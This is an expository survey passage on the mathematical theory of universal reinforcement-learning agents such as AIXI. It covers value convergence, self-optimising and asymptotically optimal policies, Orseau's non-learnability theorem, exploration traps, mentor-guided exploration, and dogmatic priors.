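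On-policy value convergence is the theorem that an agent learns the value of the policy it follows. When any policy π acts in any environment μ from the class, the difference between its value in ξ and its value in μ, given the history so far, goes to zero with probability 1. Leike proves this from the dominance of ξ over μ. Multiplying both ξ and μ by the policy's action probabilities gives two distributions over entire histories, and the one from ξ still dominates the one from μ. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event goes to zero. A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so the two values can't differ by more than that largest difference.

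The theorem needs no assumption about traps or how the agent explores. The speed prior, which is computable, has a weaker version of the same property. Leike shows that with this prior and a bounded effective horizon, the average error in the value goes to zero in every environment that a program can estimate in polynomial time.

The theorem doesn't cover actions that the agent never takes. When environment 1 had a weight of only 0.1, the agent with γ = 0.9 chose A forever. Its estimate of 0.6 for its own policy is exactly right. It expects an immediate reward of 0.1 from B. If environment 1 is the true one, B pays 1, and the agent never corrects its estimate because it never takes B.

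### Two environments that no policy can master

Solomonoff's method for sequence prediction performs nearly as well as possible on every computable source. Hutter gives two examples to show that no agent has a comparable guarantee.

His heaven-and-hell example has two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 1 to a reward of 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are reversed. Any deterministic policy therefore gets no reward in one of the two environments, where a better-informed policy would have received the maximum.

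His other example has N possible actions, of which only one is ever rewarded. An agent may fail N − 1 times before finding it. If N is 2¹⁰⁰, the right action takes about 100 bits to describe, and the agent may fail about 2¹⁰⁰ times. A universal predictor makes at most 100 mistakes on a deterministic sequence with a 100-bit description. The predictor sees the correct symbol after every mistake, but the agent learns only that one more action was wrong. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's lost reward can depend on the environment's complexity alone.

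### The self-optimising theorem

Hutter proved a relative guarantee in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). He calls a policy self-optimising if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment in a given class. If any such policy exists for the class, the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimising.

Let π* be the Bayes-optimal policy, π′ any other policy, and μ the true environment. Then

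w(μ) · [V*(μ) − V(π*, μ)] ≤ Σ w(ν) · [V*(ν) − V(π*, ν)] ≤ Σ w(ν) · [V*(ν) − V(π′, ν)]

Each bracket is the shortfall of a policy in one environment. The left inequality holds because no shortfall is negative, so adding the other environments cannot reduce the total. The right inequality holds because, by linearity, a policy's weighted values add up to its value in ξ, and no policy has a higher value in ξ than π*. Dividing by w(μ) bounds the shortfall of π* in the true environment. If μ has a weight of 1/1,000 and π′ falls short by at most 0.00001 in every environment, π* falls short by at most 0.01 in μ.

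Suppose that values are average rewards per step and that, as the lifetime grows, the shortfall of π′ goes to zero in every environment, perhaps much faster in some than in others. For any small ε, a finite number of environments carry all but ε of the total weight. Their shortfalls all become small eventually, and the other environments contribute at most ε to the weighted sum on the right. That sum therefore goes to zero, and so does the shortfall of π* in μ.

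This version compares a different policy for each lifetime. For a single agent that runs forever, Hutter uses discounted values and applies the same inequality after each history, with posterior weights. The bound would be useless if the posterior weight of μ fell to zero, but with probability 1 it stays above some positive number. This is because the weight equals w(μ) divided by the ratio ξ/μ for the history so far, and that ratio converges to a finite limit.

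The condition on π′ is also stricter here, because π′ has to approach the best value from the histories that π* has produced, not just from those it would have produced itself. The histories π* produces are hard to characterise, so one usually has to prove the condition for all sequences of past actions.

### Which classes qualify, and with what discounting

Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. He calls a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. An agent in such a process can therefore recover from its mistakes.

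A simple policy shows that the class qualifies. With a lifetime of a million steps, it acts at random for the first 10,000, or 1 per cent of the lifetime, and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The errors in these estimates are around 1 per cent, up to a factor that depends on the environment. It then acts optimally for the estimated process. For a lifetime of m steps, if the random phase lasts m^(2/3) steps, the shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3). By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall per step also goes to zero, though that policy doesn't need to follow this scheme.

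With discounting, the agent's effective horizon must grow without limit. Hutter's condition is that the ratio of successive discount weights, γₜ₊₁/γₜ, tends to 1. A period of exploration of any fixed length then takes up a vanishing share of the remaining weight. The weights 1/t² satisfy the condition, but geometric discounting doesn't because its ratio is always γ, which is less than 1. Under geometric discounting, a fixed period of exploration takes up the same share of the remaining weight whenever it begins.

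Suppose the agent that chose A forever still gives environment 1 a weight of 0.1, but its discount weights are now 1/t². Trying B now instead of one step later lowers the expected reward at this step by 0.5 and raises it at the next by 0.54. The agent therefore does better to wait until γₜ₊₁/γₜ exceeds 0.5/0.54, or about 0.926, so it takes A for 25 steps and tries B at step 26. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, the ratio is always 0.9, so the agent never tries B.

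This example is a bandit problem, in which the agent observes only rewards and each reward depends only on the latest action. Bandits are a special case of ergodic Markov decision processes. Hutter lists several other classes that allow self-optimising policies, including repeated games, prediction problems, tasks made up of independent episodes, and some partially observable processes.

The theorem applies to an agent whose prior contains only environments of a suitable class. AIXI's prior contains all computable environments, and no policy is self-optimising in that class. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for AIXI, even if its true environment is an ergodic Markov decision process. In 2003 Hutter expected that AIXI would still learn to choose well in every relevant environment, but he had no proof.

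### Pareto optimality and Legg-Hutter intelligence

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy has at least the same value in every environment of the class and a higher value in at least one. Hutter proved this for every Bayes-optimal policy. If another policy did better in one environment and no worse in the others, its weighted average value would be higher, since all the weights are positive. By linearity, this average is the policy's value in ξ, which the Bayes-optimal policy already maximizes. Pareto optimality turned out to be a very weak guarantee, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

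Balanced Pareto optimality allows gains in some environments to offset losses in others. A policy π* has this property if, for every other policy π,

Σ w(ν) · [V(π*, ν) − V(π, ν)] ≥ 0

Switching from π* to another policy may increase the value in some environments, but the weighted losses elsewhere are at least as large as the weighted gains. Suppose the switch changes the value in only two environments, one with a complexity of 10 bits and the other of 20. The simpler one has 1,024 times the weight. A policy that loses 0.1 in the complex environment can therefore gain at most 0.0001 in the simple one, whereas a loss of only 0.001 in the simple environment would allow a gain of 1, the largest possible, in the complex one. The condition therefore protects performance in simple environments much more than in complex ones.

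Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same weighted average into a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure adds up a policy's values in all computable environments, with more weight for simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

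Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale of intelligence without a discount factor, because a discount factor sets an effective horizon and any fixed horizon is too short for some task. A horizon of five moves, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. So they consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use discounting and the larger class of lower semicomputable environments. By linearity, the sum is then just the policy's value in ξ:

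Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

AIXI is defined as a policy that maximises this quantity, so it has the highest possible intelligence score. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has this maximum score. Every policy, including AIXI, scores more than 0 and less than 1, because the class includes one environment in which every reward is 0 and another in which every reward is 1.

AIXI's rank as the most intelligent agent on this measure is therefore not independent evidence that it acts well, because the result is only as convincing as the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights. In 2003, Hutter compared AIXI with the standard Bayesian solution to bandit problems, which many people regard as optimal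 because it maximises expected reward under a reasonable prior. On that view, the theorems about the true environment are not needed to justify AIXI, but they show how much harder it is to act without knowing that environment.

### The Monte Carlo approximation

Because AIXI is uncomputable, Hutter's 2003 overview includes AIXItl, a variant with bounded resources. Its computing time is proportional to t · 2^l, where t limits the running time of the programs it considers and l limits their length, so it is infeasible to run even at l = 100.

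Veness and colleagues presented the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI in 2009, replacing both halves of the formula. An exact search over ten steps with 4 actions and 16 percepts has to consider 64¹⁰ possible futures, about 10¹⁸. Their agent instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The agent updates its beliefs within each simulated future, so it can choose an action for the information it would provide.

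The agent mixes over context trees instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next symbol from a varying number of recent ones. The researchers reported encouraging results on several random and partially observable problems. The error bound still applies to an exact mixture over a smaller class like this one, but with an added term for how poorly the best model in the class fits the true environment.

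## Why a Bayes-optimal agent may never learn to act well, 2010 to 2020

In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would come to act well in every computable environment, at least on average. In some environments AIXI stops exploring too early and misses better rewards forever. Other researchers then designed agents that explore enough to approach the best possible value in every computable environment, but these agents have to try everything, including actions that could destroy them.

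### A trap and a missed opportunity

Suppose again that action A gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments, but that the first use of action B is now irreversible. B leads to a reward of 1 forever with prior probability 0.3, and otherwise to a reward of 0 forever. Its expected reward is 0.3 per step whatever the discount factor, so even a patient Bayes-optimal agent never tries it. If B would have led to the reward of 1, the agent loses 0.4 at every step and never finds out, because taking A provides no information about B.

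An agent can also give up too early where exploration is safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 and two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and spreads the rest over all values of i, with less weight on later steps. Trying action 1 at the first step and giving up if it fails has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent has to explore early. But if it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that action 1 never gives one rises to 102/103, and trying it again at any later step has a value of at most about 0.455. The agent therefore takes action 0 forever, even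 if action 1 starts to give rewards at step 200.

### Orseau's theorem

These examples use small, hand-picked classes of environments, but expanding the class to include all computable environments does not give the agent more reason to keep exploring. Orseau (2013) proved this in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, the journal version of his result. For every Bayes-optimal policy over such a class, there is an environment in the class where, from some step on, the policy's value is always 1/2 below the best possible value.

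Leike's short proof starts with an environment μ in which the agent can exploit or explore. Exploiting gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring at step t gives no reward for enough steps to cover all but 1/t of the agent's remaining discount weight, and then returns the agent to where it was.

The agent explores only finitely often in μ. If it explored infinitely often, its true value would tend to zero along the steps at which it starts to explore, because that value is at most 1/t at step t. By on-policy value convergence, the agent's estimate of its own value would also tend to zero at those steps. But the estimate can't fall below w(μ)/2, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ (if w(μ) is 1/1,000, this bound is 0.0005). Since μ is deterministic, its posterior weight never drops below w(μ), and exploiting forever has value 1/2 in μ. The agent can therefore always expect at least w(μ)/2 from exploiting,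 and no plan with a lower expected value is Bayes-optimal.

Let ν be an environment that is identical to μ until some step after the agent's last exploration. From that step on, exploring in ν always gives a reward of 1. The agent never explores again, so it receives the same percepts in ν as in μ and acts the same way. It gets a reward of 1/2 at every step where it could have had 1.

In what Orseau calls the good enough effect, the agent settles for a strategy that works well enough because it doesn't expect further exploration to gain more reward than it loses.

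### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

A policy's shortfall at a given step is the best possible value from the current history minus the policy's own value. A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if its shortfall goes to zero in every one of them. The three main versions of asymptotic optimality differ in the kind of convergence they require.

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
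| Strong | The shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 |
| Weak | The average shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected shortfall at step t goes to zero as t grows |

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. Consider a bandit problem with γ = 0.9, where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, because these steps become very rare. It isn't optimal in mean, because its value is at least 0.1 below optimal at each of them.

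In the opposite case, an agent tosses a biased coin at each step 2ᵏ and, with probability 1/k, pulls the bad arm until step 2ᵏ⁺¹. The chance of a mistake at any given step tends to zero, so this agent is optimal in mean. But with probability 1 it has infinitely many bad stretches, and at the end of each one at least half of its pulls so far have been bad, so it is not weakly optimal.

Orseau's theorem rules out all three versions for AIXI, since a shortfall that stays at 1/2 doesn't vanish in any of these senses.

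Asymptotic optimality is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with what is still achievable from its current history. An agent in an inescapable trap is asymptotically optimal, since no other policy could do better from there. In the trap example, an agent that tries B at once satisfies even the strong version, though its expected value is only 0.3. The Bayes-optimal agent has an expected value of 0.6 but isn't asymptotically optimal.

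Asymptotically optimal policies can exist for the class of all computable environments, even though no self-optimising policy does, because the requirement on them is weaker. An asymptotically optimal policy has to do well only after the histories it produces itself, whereas a self-optimising policy has to do well after any history.

### The limits for deterministic policies

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked which policies could succeed where AIXI fails. They considered the class of all deterministic computable environments.

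Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for the class of deterministic computable environments if the discount weights are computable. Consider an environment where "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing down for long stretches, because each stretch would noticeably lower its value. A second environment can match the first until then, but afterwards give a reward of 1 forever once the policy chooses down for long enough. The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

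Weak optimality allows occasional long stretches of exploration, but whether they are enough depends on the discounting. With discount weights of 1/(t(t+1)), half of the agent's remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t. To find out whether a better reward exists, the agent may have to explore from step t to step 2t, which is half of its first 2t steps. Its average shortfall can't go to zero if it does this infinitely often, but if it stops, it can miss the better reward forever. So no deterministic policy is weakly optimal with these weights. According to Leike, Lattimore later extended this result to every discount function whose effective horizon doesn't become negligible relative to the agent's age.

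Geometric discounting does allow weak optimality. Lattimore and Hutter list all the environments in the class and have the agent act optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step t, the agent also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but on average they take up fewer than 200 of the first million steps.

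The proof relies on the agent's model changing only finitely often, because the agent can never move past the true environment on the list. Suppose the final model still led to bad choices at a non-vanishing fraction of steps. Infinitely many bursts would then begin at such steps. With two actions and a horizon of h steps, each burst has a chance of about 2⁻ʰ of following the truly optimal policy for the whole horizon. One of them eventually would, and the result would contradict the model. The random choices can come from fixed Martin-Löf random sequences, which makes the policy deterministic.

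This policy is incomputable, and Lattimore and Hutter show that every weakly optimal deterministic policy must be too. The argument resembles Putnam's against computable predictors. If a policy is computable, so is the environment that computes the policy's next action and rewards only the other action.

### Agents that explore enough

A policy that randomises can escape the impossibility result for strong optimality, because it can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring goes to zero. For example, it can explore with probability 1/t at step t. But exploring for single random steps isn't enough in general. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t will explore at only one of those steps on average, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

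Three agents that explore more cleverly have optimality proofs that cover random as well as deterministic environments.

| Agent | Proved optimality | Condition on the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None |
| Inq | Strong | Bounded |

BayesExp, which Lattimore developed with Hutter, adds phases of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. It measures what it could learn by the expected information gain, which is the expected relative entropy between its beliefs after and before a period of exploration. In the example with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, trying B has an expected gain of 0.61 nats, and taking A has a gain of zero. If some plan offers an expected gain above a threshold, which slowly falls to zero over time, BayesExp follows the most informative plan for an effective horizon. Otherwise it maximises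 expected reward.

The proof works because the total expected information gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior, which is finite. If the entropy is 10 nats and the threshold is 0.01, the agent expects at most 1,000 phases of exploration, and the expected number in the true environment μ is at most 1,000/w(μ). Each phase lasts one horizon, and the horizon condition ensures that together they take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's life. In the remaining time no plan would yield much information, so the agent already predicts the results of every plan fairly accurately and can choose well among them.

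**Thompson sampling** is a method for bandit problems that William Thompson proposed in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to arbitrary countable classes. The agent samples one environment from its posterior, follows that environment's optimal policy for an effective horizon, and samples again. (Leike's thesis also uses it for several agents that learn about one another.)

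The proof again uses on-policy convergence. The agent learns to predict what happens when it follows Thompson sampling, so most of its posterior weight ends up on environments that agree with the true environment μ about this. Thompson sampling follows the optimal policy of each such environment with a probability that stays above zero. Environments that agree about the whole mixture of behaviour must therefore nearly agree about each of these policies as well. Let π_μ and π_ρ be optimal policies for μ and for a sampled environment ρ. Then, with high probability,

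V*(μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V*(ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)

So π_ρ, which the agent follows, is nearly optimal in μ.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to a plan. Leike and colleagues describe a case in which one action gives a reward of 1/2, while taking another action twice in a row means giving up some reward but might unlock a reward of 1. Even if the reward of 1 never becomes available, the agent infinitely often samples environments in which it does. After the first of the two actions, it continues with the second, although turning back would be better. At γ = 0.9, it then falls at least 0.045 short of the optimal value. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but later papers credit them with proving that it is.

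They also proved that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights decrease steadily, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Regret is how much less total undiscounted reward an agent gets over m steps than the best informed policy. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves badly for t steps and then switches to the optimal policy loses less and less value as t grows. With a constant horizon, recoverability is a very strong condition, because the environment has to allow ever faster recovery.

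In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that strong optimality is possible with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, where each expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with a probability proportional to that gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)). Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

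Unlike Thompson sampling, Inq never commits to several steps in advance. It completes an m-step expedition only if it happens to choose that expedition m times in a row. Committing to long expeditions would make the agent's value drop sharply infinitely often, even though it seems less wasteful.

As with BayesExp, the proof starts from a prior with finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues ensure with weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) for small ε > 0. If the expected information gain from m-step expeditions stayed above some positive level infinitely often, Inq would complete infinitely many of them and gain more information than the prior's entropy allows. The gains therefore go to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Since the agent then expects to learn almost nothing from even the most informative plan, its predictions must be nearly right for every plan of that length.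 The Bayes-optimal action is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq almost always takes it.

The argument applies to each fixed length m, so it needs a bounded horizon. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal for all computable environments.

They also tested approximations of the three agents in grid worlds where the agent must find a cell that dispenses rewards. On a 10 × 10 grid, the three performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson agent often sampled a world whose dispenser was beyond its six-step planning horizon and then moved at random.

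### Trying everything

All three agents try B in the trap example, and each then has a 70 per cent chance of receiving nothing forever. BayesExp tries B as soon as its threshold is below 0.61 nats. Thompson sampling has a 97 per cent chance of trying B within its first ten samples. Inq tries B with probability at least 1/2 at each step when its exploration constant is 1, the value its designers used in their experiments.

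Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is a general problem. Their theorem assumes that no policy's value approaches 1 in the true environment, so the agent can never be sure it has found the best possible rewards. Under this assumption, if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent follows every computable deterministic policy from that situation, for any given number of steps, infinitely often.

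To see why, suppose the agent tried some policy only seven times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth trial and then gives maximal rewards forever. The agent would never find those rewards, so its shortfall in that environment wouldn't go to zero.

Suppose the agent repeatedly has the opportunity to do something that has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. It will keep taking that opportunity. Its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is less than 1 in 20,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. With probability 1, therefore, either the agent destroys itself or such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that has no means of destroying itself must have lost much of its power to act. They prove the same result for weakly optimal agents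 about opportunities that arise at a non-vanishing fraction of steps.

The theorem covers any event the agent could cause, and destruction is only the most striking example. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this sense, even if the assumption about maximal rewards fails.

### Defect or reasonable caution?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior". As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he never did, although he knew he might be missing a great deal.

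Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their own criterion gives the agent no reason to avoid traps, and even forces it to explore every trap in case one contains a high reward. They also note a tension between discounting, which gives more weight to the near future, and the criterion's guarantee, which concerns only the distant future.

Exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward even without traps. In one example, a bandit problem has a safe arm that always gives a reward slightly below 1, and n other arms, one of which gives 1 and the rest nothing. With 1,000 other arms and a safe reward of 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 stays with the safe arm and loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling is estimated to lose about 500, because it tests half the other arms on average before it finds the best one.

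Lattimore and Hutter found Orseau's result surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. Leike objects that a Bayes-optimal agent keeps the bias of its prior forever. He considers asymptotic optimality the only criterion he examined that is demanding, achievable in general environments and independent of the prior.

The criticism that the agent is too cautious is strongest where mistakes do little harm. In the example where action 1 starts to yield reward at step 200, one more trial would lose half a unit of reward and gain half a unit at every later step. The example has no traps, so the danger of traps can't justify the agent's caution.

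Anyone who fully accepts the agent's prior has no reason to prefer another policy, since none has a higher expected value under that prior. The case for extra exploration therefore depends on doubts about the prior. It is strong if mistakes are reversible and weak otherwise, but an agent that considers all computable environments possible can't know in advance whether its mistakes will be reversible.

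Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise called Mentee, a Bayesian agent that explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human, choose its actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. They prove that, with a bounded horizon and a prior that includes the mentor's true policy, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. The mentor must be trusted not to cause a disaster but need not be an expert.

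In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why its main conclusion wasn't simply to prefer Bayes-optimality. The reply was that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily in the right way, because how much it explores depends entirely on its prior.

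## Priors that make almost any policy Bayes-optimal, 2015

Orseau's theorem holds for every universal prior, but it shows only that AIXI fails in some environments. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors under which AIXI follows almost any policy, however poor, in every environment where that policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold.

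### Adding one environment to a universal mixture

The constructions rely on a short lemma. Take a universal mixture ξ and any lower semicomputable environment ρ, and form

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

where q is a positive rational number, q′ is a non-negative one, and they sum to at most 1. Then ξ′ is also a universal mixture. Its prior multiplies every old weight by q and adds q′ to the weight of ρ. Every environment keeps a positive weight, and a program can still approximate the weights from below.

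With q = 0.001 and q′ = 0.999, the agent is almost certain that it is in ρ before it has seen anything. The prior weight of every other environment is divided by 1,000, as if its program were about 10 bits longer.

Müller shows in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) that the same trick works on machines. An ordinary universal computer gives a string of a million random bits a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A second computer could print that string if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise run the ordinary computer on the rest of the input. This second computer is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2.

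A predictor recovers from such a distortion. If the data differ from the favoured string, that string loses all its weight at the first wrong bit, and by the invariance theorem the total error rises by at most a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for predictors trained on data from one machine and tested on data from another. If complexities on the two machines differ by up to c bits, prior weights can differ by a factor of 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10. An agent has a further problem because its beliefs also determine which evidence it collects.

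### The indifference prior

Suppose AIXI has a finite lifetime of m steps and two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter modify a universal machine so that every program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program.

The extra bits are random, so the rest of the program receives fair coin flips whatever the agent does. If m = 3 and the agent plays 1, 0, 1, the eight settings of the extra bits turn this into each of the eight possible action sequences exactly once. The probabilities of the percepts therefore don't depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't change this, because the bits for later steps are still random however much the agent has seen.

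Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, even its shortest program has more than 1,000 bits. The machine also has to match the agent's lifetime, because if the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions reach the program unflipped and matter again.

### The dogmatic prior

The other construction works for infinite lifetimes and needs a much smaller change to the machine. Let π be any computable deterministic policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε any positive number. Then there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that, after every history π could have produced, if the value of π in ξ is above ε, the action π takes is the only optimal action under ξ′.

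The proof defines an environment ν that gives percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first action that π would not have taken, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then set

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

For ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05. They sum to less than 1, but only their ratio affects the agent's choices. By the lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture.

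While the agent follows π, every percept has the same probability in ν as in ξ, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of their weights. The posterior weight of ν stays at 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909, and that of ξ stays at about 0.091.

Following π is worth the same in ν as in ξ, which is more than 0.1 by assumption. Deviating is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so under ξ′ it is worth at most

(1/1.1) · 0 + (0.1/1.1) · 1 ≈ 0.091

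This is less than 0.1, so the agent does what π would do. The same holds for any other ε, because ε/(1 + ε) is always less than ε.

The construction also works for small classes of environments. In the earlier example, where A always gives 0.6 and B gives 1 or 0, an agent with γ = 0.9 valued trying B at 0.678 and so explored. Let ξ be that two-environment mixture and π the policy of always choosing A. With the dogmatic prior for ε = 0.1, trying B is worth 0.678/11, or about 0.062, so the agent chooses A forever.

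The proof uses the computability of π once, to show that ν is lower semicomputable, as the lemma requires. A program for ν has to compare each of the agent's actions with π before it continues to copy ξ, which it can do if π is computable. If π is not computable, ν may not belong to the class.

Since ν and ξ agree about everything that happens on π, no evidence gathered on π can refute the prior. In the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter objected to a simpler example, in which the agent believes it is in a hell that pays a tiny reward for one particular output, because such an agent would soon notice that its actual rewards were different. To avoid this, the environment has to copy the normal one along the favoured policy.

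A single deviation from π could be enough for the agent to rule out ν. Under ν, a deviation leads to a blank percept with no reward, so if the agent sees anything else, the weight of ν drops to zero and only ξ remains. But the agent doesn't deviate until it expects so little reward from π that it has almost nothing to lose.

Leike and Hutter also calculate how far the modified machine is from the original. A header of about log₂(1/ε) bits is enough for the modified machine to run the original's programs. For ε = 0.1 that is 4 bits, so a predictor using the modified machine would lose at most 4 ln 2, or 2.8 nats, over an infinite sequence. However, an agent using it could miss most of the available reward forever.

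### Imitating any computable policy

With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's value comes arbitrarily close to that of any chosen computable policy π in every environment. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the discount weight. There are finitely many histories of that length or shorter, and π has a positive value in ξ after each of them, so we can set ε below the smallest of these values, though it may have to be extremely small. AIXI then copies π for 459 steps, and the two values differ by less than 0.01.

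If the lifetime is finite, π doesn't have to be computable, because a program can store π's actions for the finitely many histories in a table. So for every policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI has to follow that policy for its whole lifetime.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, well above a small ε, so a dogmatic AIXI sticks to it and does worse than an agent that guesses at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward would still predict well, since threats about the future don't affect its choices. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm whose expected reward isn't zero. According to Leike, AIXItl has the same weakness.

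Dogmatic priors don't threaten the self-optimising theorem for ergodic Markov decision processes, because hell is a trap and that class therefore can't include ν.

### The subjectivity of Legg-Hutter intelligence

A policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its value in ξ, so it changes with the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter show how extreme the change can be, first by altering the agent and then by altering the measure.

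When the measure is fixed, an agent that minimises expected reward has the lowest score. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to that score by storing the agent's first few thousand actions in a table. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy also scores close to the minimum.

With AIXI held fixed, the measure can put 99 per cent of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A dogmatic prior can also bring any computable policy, even one that does nothing, within ε of the highest score.

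*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) gives two reasons for comparing agents in another way. The score depends on the machine, and environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior weights, but every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose some policy σ did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in one. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history h that both can produce.

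Leike and Hutter build an environment that replays the percepts of h whatever the agent does. At the next step, it starts giving a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than σ, which contradicts the assumption. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a first disagreement at step 3, the difference in value is 0.81.

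The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to store one history and one action. It also needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is just as trivial for many smaller classes of environments.

### The search for a natural machine

One could object that nobody would choose such strange machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and ask what other properties a good machine should have.

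Müller had already tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another. In his example, the strange computer needs one extra bit to simulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary computer needs the million-bit string to simulate the strange one. He therefore studied a random walk in which each step feeds a random bit to a universal computer, turning it into the computer that processes the remaining input. The walk is restricted to computers that are still universal. If it had stable long-run frequencies, it would rarely visit computers that are hard to simulate, and the frequencies could serve as natural weights.

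No such frequencies exist. Müller constructs an infinite chain of universal computers in which the walk moves from the ith computer to the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so the walk has at least that chance of moving along the chain forever without returning to its start.

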